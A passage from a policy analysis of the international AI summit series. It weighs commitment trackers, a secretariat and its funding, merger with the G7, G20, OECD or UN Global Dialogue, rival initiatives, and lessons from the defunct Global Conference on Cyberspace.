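- **Deadline:** the Geneva summit, 21 June 2027.
- **Halfway review:** October 2026.
- **Status:** green for published, amber for in progress, red for no sign of work.

The colours come from an approach participants discussed for tracking the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records. Another model was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which countries disclose information about their oil, gas and mining industries. The North American group liked the idea of a fuller system with named members and annual reviews, but recognised that a simple tracker might be a more realistic start.

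If Switzerland had kept a register like this, anyone could now see which companies had begun work. Partnership on AI has offered to track promises, and a civil society group unofficially reviewed the Seoul pledges, but neither can require companies to provide information. Whoever kept an official register could at least ask for it on the host's behalf.

The register would be much less useful for government declarations, because a reviewer can't sensibly give a red mark to a country that "took note" of a charter. Some participants wanted stronger wording, and the Latin American group asked for enforceable language on human rights, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains. But many governments would probably refuse to sign such a text, so the register would contain fewer promises, though they would be clearer.

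Some governments and companies might also promise less if they knew somebody would check. A host that judges its summit by the number of signatures could find this unwelcome, but a vague promise that nobody can check is worth little. Choosing who assigns the colours is a more serious problem. Switzerland might hesitate to mark an important guest red weeks before its summit, so an outside group would need to make the assessments, and somebody would have to pay it.

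### Where would a secretariat sit, and who would pay?

A permanent office could maintain the register, brief new hosts and keep working groups going. Its location would be contentious, because governments expect to gain influence by hosting international organisations.

The OECD already supports the G20 and hosts the Global Partnership on AI, so it has relevant experience. But China is not an OECD member and might not trust the organisation. Velasco and colleagues raise this objection themselves and note that even the OECD's work for the G20 is controversial.

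In a May 2025 draft, the Swiss ministries complained that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York. They also wrote that other countries, particularly in the Gulf, were trying to gain influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations. The ministries wanted a summit partly to protect Geneva's position. India, Switzerland and the Emirates might therefore find it easy to agree on a handover document but very hard to agree on where to put an office.

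A small office would not need a single headquarters, because governments could lend officials who stayed in their own capitals and worked part-time for the series. The staff of the International AI Safety Report already work from both Britain and Quebec. A scattered team would be slower and less independent, but it could still keep records and prepare a handover.

The cost need not be high. Six officials at, say, 200,000 francs a year each would cost 1.2 million francs a year. That is about a fifth of the estimate for the main event in Geneva, and roughly a tenth of the 13 million euros, excluding security, that the Swiss ministries believed the Paris summit had cost.

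Rival powers may still refuse to contribute. Brookings described a widening divide between the United States and China over AI in the summer of 2026. China has proposed an international AI organisation of its own, and the Trump administration opposes a global framework for governing AI. Neither has much reason to strengthen an office that the other might influence.

A few middle-sized countries could easily cover 1.2 million francs, so the office could open without either power's money. But if Britain, Canada and Japan paid for it, China might see it as an office run by American allies. Adding India, Switzerland, the Emirates or Singapore as funders would help. The staff could also stick to uncontroversial tasks such as keeping the register, since a government may trust them to record its promises but not to draft a declaration.

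Private money is less promising. By December 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and others had pledged 2.5 million francs for the Swiss summit, 1.75 million of it in writing. Donors needed a link to Switzerland, and the organisers offered the larger sponsors places on panels. These donors were paying to support and take part in a Swiss event, and an office that reminds governments of old promises would offer them much less publicity.

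### Would hosts accept less control?

Hosts value their freedom to shape a summit, and Velasco and colleagues worry that too much structure would cost the series its high-level support. The Swiss papers make it possible to check this worry against one government's actual reasons for hosting. The ministries gave five:

- to show off Swiss AI research and business;
- to act as a bridge-builder between rival powers;
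- to strengthen Geneva as a centre of international cooperation;
- to promote AI that serves the public and respects international law;
- to encourage Swiss companies and public bodies to use AI more.

Switzerland could pursue most of these aims even if other governments set the agenda for a half-day session on advanced AI. Only its aim on international law clearly depends on choosing what governments discuss. France and India also used their summits to attract investment, which would not require control over such a session. Losing part of the agenda may therefore harm a host's aims less than the memo suggests.

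Control over the final text matters more to a host. If a committee insisted on language about severe risks and the United States publicly refused to sign, the host would get the blame. India avoided this by writing a declaration that the United States could accept. Without the memo's rule that hosts keep authority over deliverables, many governments might not volunteer to host.

The ministries raised a different objection to planning far ahead. In December 2025, a year and a half before the Geneva summit, they declined to choose its themes because a list drawn up then would probably be out of date within months. A multi-year roadmap could also go out of date if it named particular models or techniques, but broader questions stay relevant for much longer. For example, governments have still not agreed on when a model's risks become severe, although ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 planned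 to work on this. Velasco and colleagues also want the roadmap to be updated regularly.

A host's freedom to choose the format doesn't guarantee that leaders will be involved. The Swiss ministries could have proposed a meeting of presidents and prime ministers, but preferred one for ministers. They estimated that hosting leaders would add several million francs to the cost, and thought it would draw less extra attention to Switzerland than to a country with a powerful president.

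Velasco and colleagues consider a lack of political will a bigger problem than the choice of structure, and they may be right. Switzerland is one of the richest countries and spent months lobbying to host the 2027 summit. Yet in May 2025 its ministries wrote that the summit could not take place there unless they filled a funding gap of about 2 million francs. They may have exaggerated the risk to encourage sponsors. Still, a government that hesitates to spend 2 million francs on its own summit is unlikely to give much to a permanent office that supports other countries' summits.

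No government has adopted the Oxford plan, and lack of will is probably only part of the reason. No body has the authority to accept or reject it for the whole series. A host can change its own summit but will get little credit for making the next one easier to run. Velasco and colleagues recognised that structure depends on political support, but their timetable assumed that governments would provide it within months.

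### What has Switzerland decided?

At the workshop in May 2026, Swiss officials said they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums. They wanted to help establish continuity for its results. This was the clearest sign so far that a host might try to change the series as well as run its own summit.

They have since announced little to that end. In August the Swiss Federal Council set the theme and priorities and appointed a delegate. The Council also wanted partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", but did not mention a secretariat, a register or a formal troika. The draft budget from the previous December has no line for work after the summit, although the ministries planned to cover most staff costs separately.

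Switzerland may prefer to rely on existing organisations. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said his country would build on forums such as AI for Good and the OECD and act as a neutral facilitator, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. That would avoid the cost of a new office, but those organisations would need to agree to take on the summits' unfinished work.

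The ministries' draft decision from December 2025 called for another report to the Federal Council by the end of 2026, with proposals on how to proceed if necessary. By early December 2026, the Council had announced no plan for who would follow up on the Geneva summit's results.

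## Should the summits be merged into the G7, the G20, the OECD or the United Nations?

Swiss officials want to build on existing organisations, and governments could go further and hand the summit series to one of them. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations all work on AI already. Each has a settled membership, and the OECD and the UN also have permanent staff, so a merger would give the series much of what it lacks.

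The Bletchley Park summit brought the United States, China and the leading AI companies together to discuss the most advanced AI systems, which none of the four bodies does. The AI summits no longer quite do that either. Their subjects have also moved closer to the UN's, which weakens the case for keeping the summits separate.

| Forum | Members | US and China both belong? | Secretariat | Seat for companies | Focus on advanced AI | Present AI work |
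|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | No, only the US | None | If the host invites them | Partly | Hiroshima AI Process; child safety online |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | None | Through a business group | No | Shared principles since 2019 |
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | Mostly rich countries; the partnership adds others, such as India | No, only the US | Yes, in Paris | Through advisory and expert groups | Partly | Principles; company reports; definitions of AI incidents |
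| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Yes | Shared by four UN bodies | Yes | No, safety is one theme of four | Yearly meeting; scientific panel |
| AI summits | No list; the host invites | Both have attended | None | Yes, and companies sign pledges | Strong in 2023, weaker since | Declarations and company pledges |

### The G7 is small and reliable, but China is outside it

The G7 would give the summits a small group of leaders who meet every year and mostly keep their commitments. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts members' compliance at 74% for the group's commitments on AI and quantum computing and 91% for the digital commitments they made in 2025. These figures don't show how demanding the commitments were, and a group that promises only what its members already intend to do will score well.

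Companies now take part in G7 summits too. At the Évian summit in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. Brookings calls this unprecedented, though Kirton points to a similar session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. France hosted both summits, so companies' access to the G7 may depend on the host as much as their access to the AI summits does.

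The G7 doesn't guarantee continuity either. Its members updated the reporting framework of their Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026, but according to Brookings, the texts their leaders issued at Évian a month later did not mention the process. The framework can continue without the leaders' attention because OECD staff run it.

China's absence from the G7 is a bigger problem. Kirton writes that all the G7 leaders want to stop China from winning the race in AI and quantum computing, and he counts this unity in the group's favour. But that shared aim is unlikely to encourage China to accept limits the G7 drew up.

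An agreement among G7 countries could still cover most of the leading developers. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15% for China. Such an agreement may be enough to set a common testing standard, but it would not be enough to hold back a dangerous model, because the G7 countries would worry that China was going ahead with a similar one.

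### The G20 has the right members and the OECD has the staff

The United States and China belong to the G20, as do 12 of the 16 governments on the Oxford memo's tentative list of core members. Britain started the AI summits, but it wants to take one of their subjects, international AI standards, to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

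At a G20 summit, however, leaders must divide their attention between AI and issues such as trade, debt and wars. The group also works by consensus, so either power could block a passage on standards, whereas the host of an AI summit can publish the passage even if a country refuses to sign. And since the G20 has no secretariat of its own, the country that takes over the presidency from Britain could drop the subject.

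The OECD could offer more continuity. It has already absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of governments founded in 2020 and which merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. But China belongs to neither body, and a merger would let OECD members decide whether it could take part in the summits. The OECD is better suited to jobs such as collecting company reports and keeping a common definition of an AI incident, which it can do without taking over the summits.

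### What is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The Global Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), settles many of the matters that AI summit hosts decide for themselves:

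- The Dialogue meets for up to two days alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York.
- Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.
- Its discussions cover seven areas, including safety, human rights and help for countries with little AI capacity.
- It may not deal with military AI.

Four parts of the UN share the job of running the Dialogue's secretariat: the telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, the digital technology office and the Secretary-General's own office. Because they must do this within their existing resources, the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions, as *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out. For the first session, the United Nations lists just four organisations that helped participants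 from developing countries to attend.

The Dialogue's first session took place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. By the UN's count it drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, more countries attended than at any AI summit so far. The AI summits attract more leaders, though, and India expected over 20 in New Delhi. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue, which Brookings describes as working-level participation.

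The session produced no declaration, because the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The co-chairs instead recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", which probably no government would dispute. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were that AI holds promise if governments weigh the risks and build capacity, that deep divides between countries persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

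The UN defends this format as one that lets every country take part equally without the constraints of a negotiation. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, notes in *UN AI Governance* that an unnegotiated summary carries less political weight. Both are right, because leaving the summary unnegotiated gives governments no reason to boycott the meeting but also makes the summary weaker.

According to IT-Online, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped the session would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the signing of the UN Charter there in 1945. The meeting lasts two days and cannot negotiate, so it could at most prepare for such an agreement.

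The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, comes closer to negotiation. It will take place about seven weeks before the Geneva AI summit. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The resolution gives them the extra task of consulting governments and agreeing on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue.

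That review is due in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution calls for yearly meetings but arranges only two. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for just one more meeting. Merging the AI summits into the Dialogue now would move them into a forum whose own future is undecided.

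### Two scientific reports, one Yoshua Bengio

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026).

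The panel must publish an annual summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, just before the first Dialogue. One finding was that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

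Those co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, so he leads the main scientific assessment in both systems.

Because Bengio has a role in both reports, he can stop the two teams from duplicating each other's work. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that the reports cover many of the same risks, but governments should be careful about treating that overlap as agreement between two independent sources. A government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to doubt both reports.

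Sharing evidence between the Safety Report and the UN panel seems safer than merging them, at least until governments have decided what happens to the panel after its first term. The panel could give the Safety Report the permanent home it still lacks. The resolution lets the panel add briefs on particular themes to its yearly report, and one of these could cover the most capable models. But the Safety Report would lose depth and freedom in a merger. Bengio chooses its writers and can time its publication for the next AI summit, whereas the panel has to cover everything from child safety to culture, and the General Assembly appoints its members.

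### Do the summits still have a niche of their own?

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco argued that the series would struggle in such a crowded field unless it offered something distinct. She proposed a niche with three parts:

1. Companies and civil society take part alongside governments.
2. The summits deal mainly with advanced AI.
3. Their agenda stays close to the work of the AI safety institutes.

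She argues that no other major forum concentrated on advanced AI at the time, and that the safety commitments companies made at Seoul could not have come out of a meeting designed for states, such as the G7 or G20. She also argues that the institutes needed somewhere to agree on shared research, common tests and perhaps a joint response to emergencies.

The summits have kept only the first part of this list. Many companies attended in Paris and New Delhi, as did civil society, with restrictions. But this no longer sets the summits apart, because company executives have eaten with the G7 leaders, and each theme at the UN Dialogue had one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. The summits' remaining advantage is that companies sign pledges there.

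The summits in Paris and New Delhi focused less on advanced AI, as safety became a small part of much wider programmes. The summits' link with the safety institutes has also weakened, since the institutes' network doesn't need a summit to do its work.

The Geneva summit does not seem likely to restore the summits' niche. The two priorities that BAKOM lists, progress for all and safe use, overlap heavily with the UN Dialogue's four themes: opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

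If a distinct niche justifies a separate series, as Velasco argues, then a series without one is hard to justify. Swiss members of parliament who want Geneva to concentrate on global AI risks are in effect asking their government to return the summits to that niche. The established forums still leave it largely unfilled, so Switzerland could do this if it wanted to.

### The arguments for merging, and the replies

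Few people explicitly argue for closing the summits and giving their work to another body. Most arguments for a merger come from people who want one forum to lead on AI generally.

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, make the fullest argument for the UN. They count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide and 118 countries left out of the international ones. They argue that rules written by small clubs will reflect the interests of the few countries and companies that build AI. They want the Dialogue to gather the scattered efforts into one "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models.

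The strongest argument for merging the summits into the UN is legitimacy. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats at a February 2026 meeting described the UN as the only forum where all countries have an equal seat. Defenders of the AI summits can reply that more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi, so participation is no longer limited to a small group. But those countries came as guests. Having a right to attend is better than depending on an invitation, though that right matters less in a forum that doesn't negotiate.

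Camelli and de Mooij also argue from precedent, writing that governments made progress on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness only when they brought scattered initiatives into a single framework. The climate talks offer mixed support for this, since governments failed to agree a pact at COP31. The Trump administration already rejects a global framework for AI, and in a single forum that works by consensus, its objection could stop everyone else.

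The plan also has an internal difficulty, because Camelli and de Mooij want a text that governments can "negotiate and implement" but describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format. The common understandings due from the 2027 co-chairs might resolve this. However, a testing framework would need much more detailed bargaining, and Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

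Moving the summits to the UN would probably also change what they discuss. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for countries with few data centres and AI specialists, but the governments' choice suggests that a forum run by all 193 of them would spend less time on the risks of the most advanced systems, which were the reason for the Bletchley Park summit.

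The most practical complaint is that there are too many meetings. At the workshop that Switzerland co-hosted in May 2026, the Latin American group named "summit proliferation" as a governance problem in itself, according to the Global Network Initiative. For every extra forum, a small foreign ministry has to send another delegation, and a civil society group needs an air fare it may not be able to afford. Richer governments and large companies can send someone to everything, so a crowded calendar favours them.

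I find no good reply to that complaint except that a merger may not cure it.

After a merger, the UN would still hold AI for Good, the G7 and G20 would still discuss AI, and the summits' hosts could start something new. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that people who answered a Swiss consultation in April 2026 were frustrated with summits that produce principles without putting them into practice. Moving to a Dialogue would not address that frustration, because it doesn't negotiate principles at all.

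Keeping several forums also provides some protection if one stalls or ends. After the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, the UN could still create its Dialogue that August, and if the Dialogue ends after 2027, the AI summits can carry on. This is a good reason to keep separate forums only if they differ, since two broad meetings with the same themes and guests mostly duplicate each other.

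### New rivals in 2026

While researchers debated where the summits belong, governments started other projects.

China is building the **World AI Cooperation Organization**, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters planned in the city. China is thus following the usual order of founding an organization before holding its meetings, which the AI summits reversed.

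A signed agreement doesn't make the organisation important. Speakers at the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and one view was that it offered more show than clear commitments. It could still become useful to countries that want help building their own AI industries. As a home for the summits, it has the opposite problem to the G7, because the United States is not a member.

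The **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is closer to the summits' original purpose. The Call, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to by a different name, is separate from the statement from the 2025 Paris summit. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Four non-profit groups also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio heads.

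The Paris Call meets two parts of Velasco's test better than New Delhi did, because it covers frontier models and companies signed it alongside governments. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Switzerland and every past summit host except France had not signed at the launch either.

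The Paris Call shows how easily a former host can fill this niche without waiting for the next summit. The Call is open to new signatories, so Switzerland could hold a session on it in Geneva, where companies might add the deadlines it lacks. Otherwise, it may become another text to keep track of.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Dialogue can't negotiate such a framework under its present rules, so governments would need to change its mandate or start a separate process. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, which leaves his successor to pursue the proposal. The Geneva summit falls about halfway through the year he proposed, and leaders could at least say there whether they want a framework.

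### Links that stop short of a merger

Forums can share dates, venues, reports and people while keeping their own rules. One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. The UN similarly describes its Dialogue as a complement to the G7, G20 and OECD.

Some of these links already exist. In July 2025 Anne Bouverot, who had run the Paris summit, co-chaired a governance meeting at ITU's AI for Good conference with an official from the United Arab Emirates, which is expected to host the 2028 summit. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises the discussions. A year later, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke on the opening day of the UN Dialogue and called for a process open to all kinds of participants (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls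 for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

Geneva has also hosted separate events at the same place and time, an arrangement called **co-location**. Digital Watch's *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit* describes how the UN Dialogue, AI for Good and a UN forum on the information society shared one week in July 2026. The Dialogue and AI for Good were both held at Palexpo, so people could attend both in one trip, but separate registrations let each event keep control of its guest list.

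The 2027 summit will almost certainly be held alongside AI for Good in the same way. The Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit* lists the UN conference at Palexpo from 21 to 25 June, so the two events open on the same day in the same building. ITU slides from May 2026 already showed the summit, wrongly named the "Swiss AI Action Summit", beside ITU's own 2027 event, so the plan was evidently well advanced by then. Switzerland also co-convenes AI for Good, which should make the arrangements easier.

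Co-location partly addresses the complaint about too many meetings, because a small delegation can cover two events on one trip. It doesn't reduce the number of speeches or texts. It could also make the summit look secondary to a trade fair, and a civil society group with a pass for AI for Good may still not be admitted to the summit.

Linking summit commitments to other processes would achieve more than merging the summits. Participants in the May workshop suggested connecting the commitments to the UN Dialogue, national AI strategies and human rights reporting, so that someone would follow up on them. The Asian group added that Switzerland should work with the UN process without diverting effort from it.

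The 2027 calendar suits this quite well. The UN panel's next report will inform the New York session in May, and Swiss officials will then have seven weeks to bring the report's findings to Geneva. They could also take any common understandings the two co-chairs have reached and ask a smaller group to work out what these mean for the most advanced systems. The co-chairs would have to finish in time for that, and the resolution doesn't require them to finish before the review, which will begin in September at the earliest.

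## Should the series be allowed to end, and what happened to others like it?

The AI summits will end if no government offers to host the next one, even if nobody decides to end them. A series of conferences on cyberspace, which also began in Britain and later met in Seoul and New Delhi, ended this way after its fifth conference in 2017.

### What would be gained by stopping?

Hardly anyone seems to have called publicly for the AI summits to end. The critics who wrote after Paris and New Delhi mostly want better summits, so the case for stopping has to be pieced together from their complaints.

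The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, comes closest to calling for an end to the summits. Its essay on the New Delhi summit, *Reframing Impact*, asks whether civil society groups that try to hold technology companies to account should "even engage". It objects that the summits' formal commitments deal with a narrow set of future risks and largely neglect jobs, competition and children's safety today. It also considers talk of collective solutions out of place while some governments are undermining international cooperation. These are reasons for campaigners to stay away, but the essay does not ask governments to stop meeting.

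Other critics object that the summits resemble trade fairs. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, writes that the shift from safety and regulation towards innovation, already visible in Paris, had "reached its logical conclusion" in New Delhi. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* describes a programme with AI for everyone, including the cement sector, and a week that produced mostly investment announcements. Gupta (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, reached a similar verdict the day before the summit opened, based on the preparations.

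Amnesty International found that the New Delhi summit had secured no concrete commitments to halt "destructive practices" by governments and companies, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). It argued that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald, says the Bletchley Park summit came closest to concrete government commitments. If so, the three later summits have been a decline, though that undervalues the Seoul summit, where companies promised safety frameworks and many of them delivered.

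Then there is the crowded calendar. People were already complaining in June 2023, when Britain announced the first summit, that it added another process to a crowded field, as Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) noted. The field has since become much more crowded. In about six weeks of summer 2026, by Brookings' account, officials could have attended:

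- the G7 summit in Évian;
- an American summit on technology supply chains in Washington;
- the UN Dialogue, AI for Good and a UN forum on the information society, all in Geneva;
- the World AI Conference in Shanghai;
- digital meetings of the Pacific economies' forum APEC.

The AI summit series did not meet that summer. When it does meet, people who travel to it can still struggle to take part. Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that in New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio was stuck at a roadblock for 45 minutes and had to address a gathering at the Canadian embassy by blurry video link. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI company, missed dinner with the prime minister after four hours in traffic.

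The crowded calendar is the better argument for ending the series. A new host could fix the traffic, the trade fair and perhaps the weak declarations, but even a well-run summit takes months of work from officials who could be writing domestic rules or testing models.

### What would be lost?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley Park and defended the summit soon afterwards. "Deadlines and the need to generate activity for them matter in bureaucracies," he wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, and he counted big technology companies among them. He also valued China's attendance, since global rules would mean little without it. Although he thought the Bletchley texts were thin, he wrote that "the alternative was not a better summit" but nothing.

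The point about deadlines has held up well, since companies rushed to publish safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. But most of the governments' declarations set no deadlines.

Martin's claim about the alternative was fair in 2023 but is weaker now. Governments can discuss AI at the UN, and France has shown with the Paris Call that it can collect companies' signatures without a summit in the series. Company chiefs can also meet heads of government elsewhere. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members, which Brookings describes as pairing leaders from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Singapore with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. But its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it is hardly a substitute for talks on the most capable models.

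The AI summits still bring American and Chinese officials together with the leading companies, which few of the alternatives can do. Participants have made little use of this lately, so the reason to keep the summits is mainly what they could still achieve.

Defenders can also argue that a series is hard to restart. If the summits stopped, officials would lose their contacts, other governments would stop setting aside time for them, and the next organiser would have to argue again about whether to invite China. This is plausible, but Britain organised the first summit in less than five months. Another determined government could presumably do the same after a serious AI accident, when leaders would be keen to attend, though restarting in a quiet year would be harder.

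### The cyberspace conferences

In 2011 William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, proposed an international meeting on "rules of the road" for cyberspace. Russia, China and two other countries were promoting a code of conduct at the UN that stressed national sovereignty, and Britain wanted to advance a more open model. Hague's proposal led to the Global Conference on CyberSpace, also called the London Process. It had no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each host ran its own conference.

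IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank, follows the cyberspace conferences through their first four meetings. In Budapest in 2012, European governments stressed human rights so heavily that the Chinese representative asked whether he had come to a conference on human rights or cybersecurity. South Korea prepared a statement before the 2013 Seoul meeting and drew 43 ministerial-level participants, but Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance overshadowed the event.

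In IDSA's view, the series then began to lose momentum when governments learned that the next conference was two years away. The Dutch prepared well for it, budgeting 15 million euros, supporting 13 preparatory events around the world and letting civil society comment on the final statement. But only 21 countries sent ministers to The Hague in April 2015, and Russia and China were barely represented.

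Mexico had offered to host the fifth Global Conference on Cyberspace in 2016 or 2017, and the *Chair's Statement* from the 2015 conference welcomed the offer. Mexico later withdrew and India took its place, but the announcement came only in December 2016, eleven months before the conference (GFCE, *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017*). By then IDSA was calling the process "moribund" and advising governments to name each host well in advance.

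The New Delhi conference was a success in attendance. The first conference had attracted 700 delegates, according to the Internet Society's *Global Conference on Cyber Space (GCCS 2017)*. India counted close to 4,000 from 124 nations, according to Kamel's *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). But India had to replace its planned "Delhi Declaration" with a chair's statement, and its speakers concentrated on the country's own digital schemes, according to Global Partners Digital's *GCCS2017* (2017). Only 5% of the participants came from universities and civil society.

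### Why did nobody host a sixth?

No government seems to have explained this publicly. The best evidence is a discussion held in Geneva, a month after the New Delhi conference, among people who had followed the series. Its captions, published as the Internet Governance Forum's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), are full of errors but clear enough on the main points.

One participant asked whether there was a process for selecting a new host, and nobody described one. Another speaker complained that a new government took over every two years with "almost no overlap", so each had to learn the job from scratch, although the Dutch had tried to hand over their work to India. With no secretariat, nobody was responsible for finding a sixth host. In *Reflections on a Global and Cyber heavy week at GCCS and GFCE*, Kolkman (2017) already referred to the "yet unknown next host".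 Global Partners Digital expected a conference in 2019 but didn't know who would hold it.

The New Delhi conference had also given potential hosts little reason to volunteer. It fell on the American Thanksgiving holiday, and one speaker in Geneva blamed the date for the absence of American officials and for other governments pulling out. The same speaker still called the series "a process worth saving". Deborah Brown, speaking from a civil society perspective, wondered whether there would be another conference and whether anyone should care. She argued that campaigners had limited time and had spent much of it complaining about access to an event with few results. Matthew Shears of Global Partners Digital put the time commitment at nine months to a year. The AI Now Institute has asked much the same question as Brown about the AI summits.

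Meanwhile, discussion of cybersecurity moved to the UN. In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel processes on it, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States, according to IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*. Both began in 2019, when people had expected the sixth conference. Cyber diplomats now had two forums to attend, and their governments had a stake in the outcome of each.

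The cyberspace series most likely stopped because nobody was responsible for continuing it, at a time when the UN was giving governments other work to do. Rivalry between the great powers can't be the whole explanation. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024) argues that this rivalry encouraged informal forums by making formal cooperation on cybersecurity difficult. If so, an informal conference should have been well placed to survive.

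The UN eventually got a permanent body on cybersecurity, which held its first substantive session in July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The discussion that the London Process started therefore continued after the process ended, but that session came almost nine years after the last conference.

### The part that survived

The Dutch had launched the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) at the 2015 conference. It helps countries improve their defences against cyberattacks by sharing expertise and matching those that need help with those that can give it. Its founding members were 29 countries, seven companies and six international organisations. It now has more than 260 members and partners.

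The Dutch gave the GFCE a permanent staff within five months of its launch. Its secretariat had hired people, rented an office and started full operations by 1 September 2015. The secretariat is still in The Hague, where it runs the network's logistics and acts as its contact point, according to Dialogic's *Evaluatie van het Global Forum on Cyber Expertise*, an evaluation for the Dutch foreign ministry. The Dutch government later set up a GFCE foundation with its own board.

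The forum now organises its own conferences. The Swiss foreign ministry hosted the second in Geneva in May 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Conference on Cyber Capacity Building (GC3B) 2025*. The forum's funding is less settled than its staffing, and it expects members to contribute financially, according to GFCE's *Implementation Plan Executive Summary* (2025).

However, the GFCE served only part of the original purpose. Hague had wanted agreement on how states should behave in cyberspace, but the GFCE is a forum for practical training and doesn't negotiate such agreements. Governments took that work to the UN.

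### Three other series

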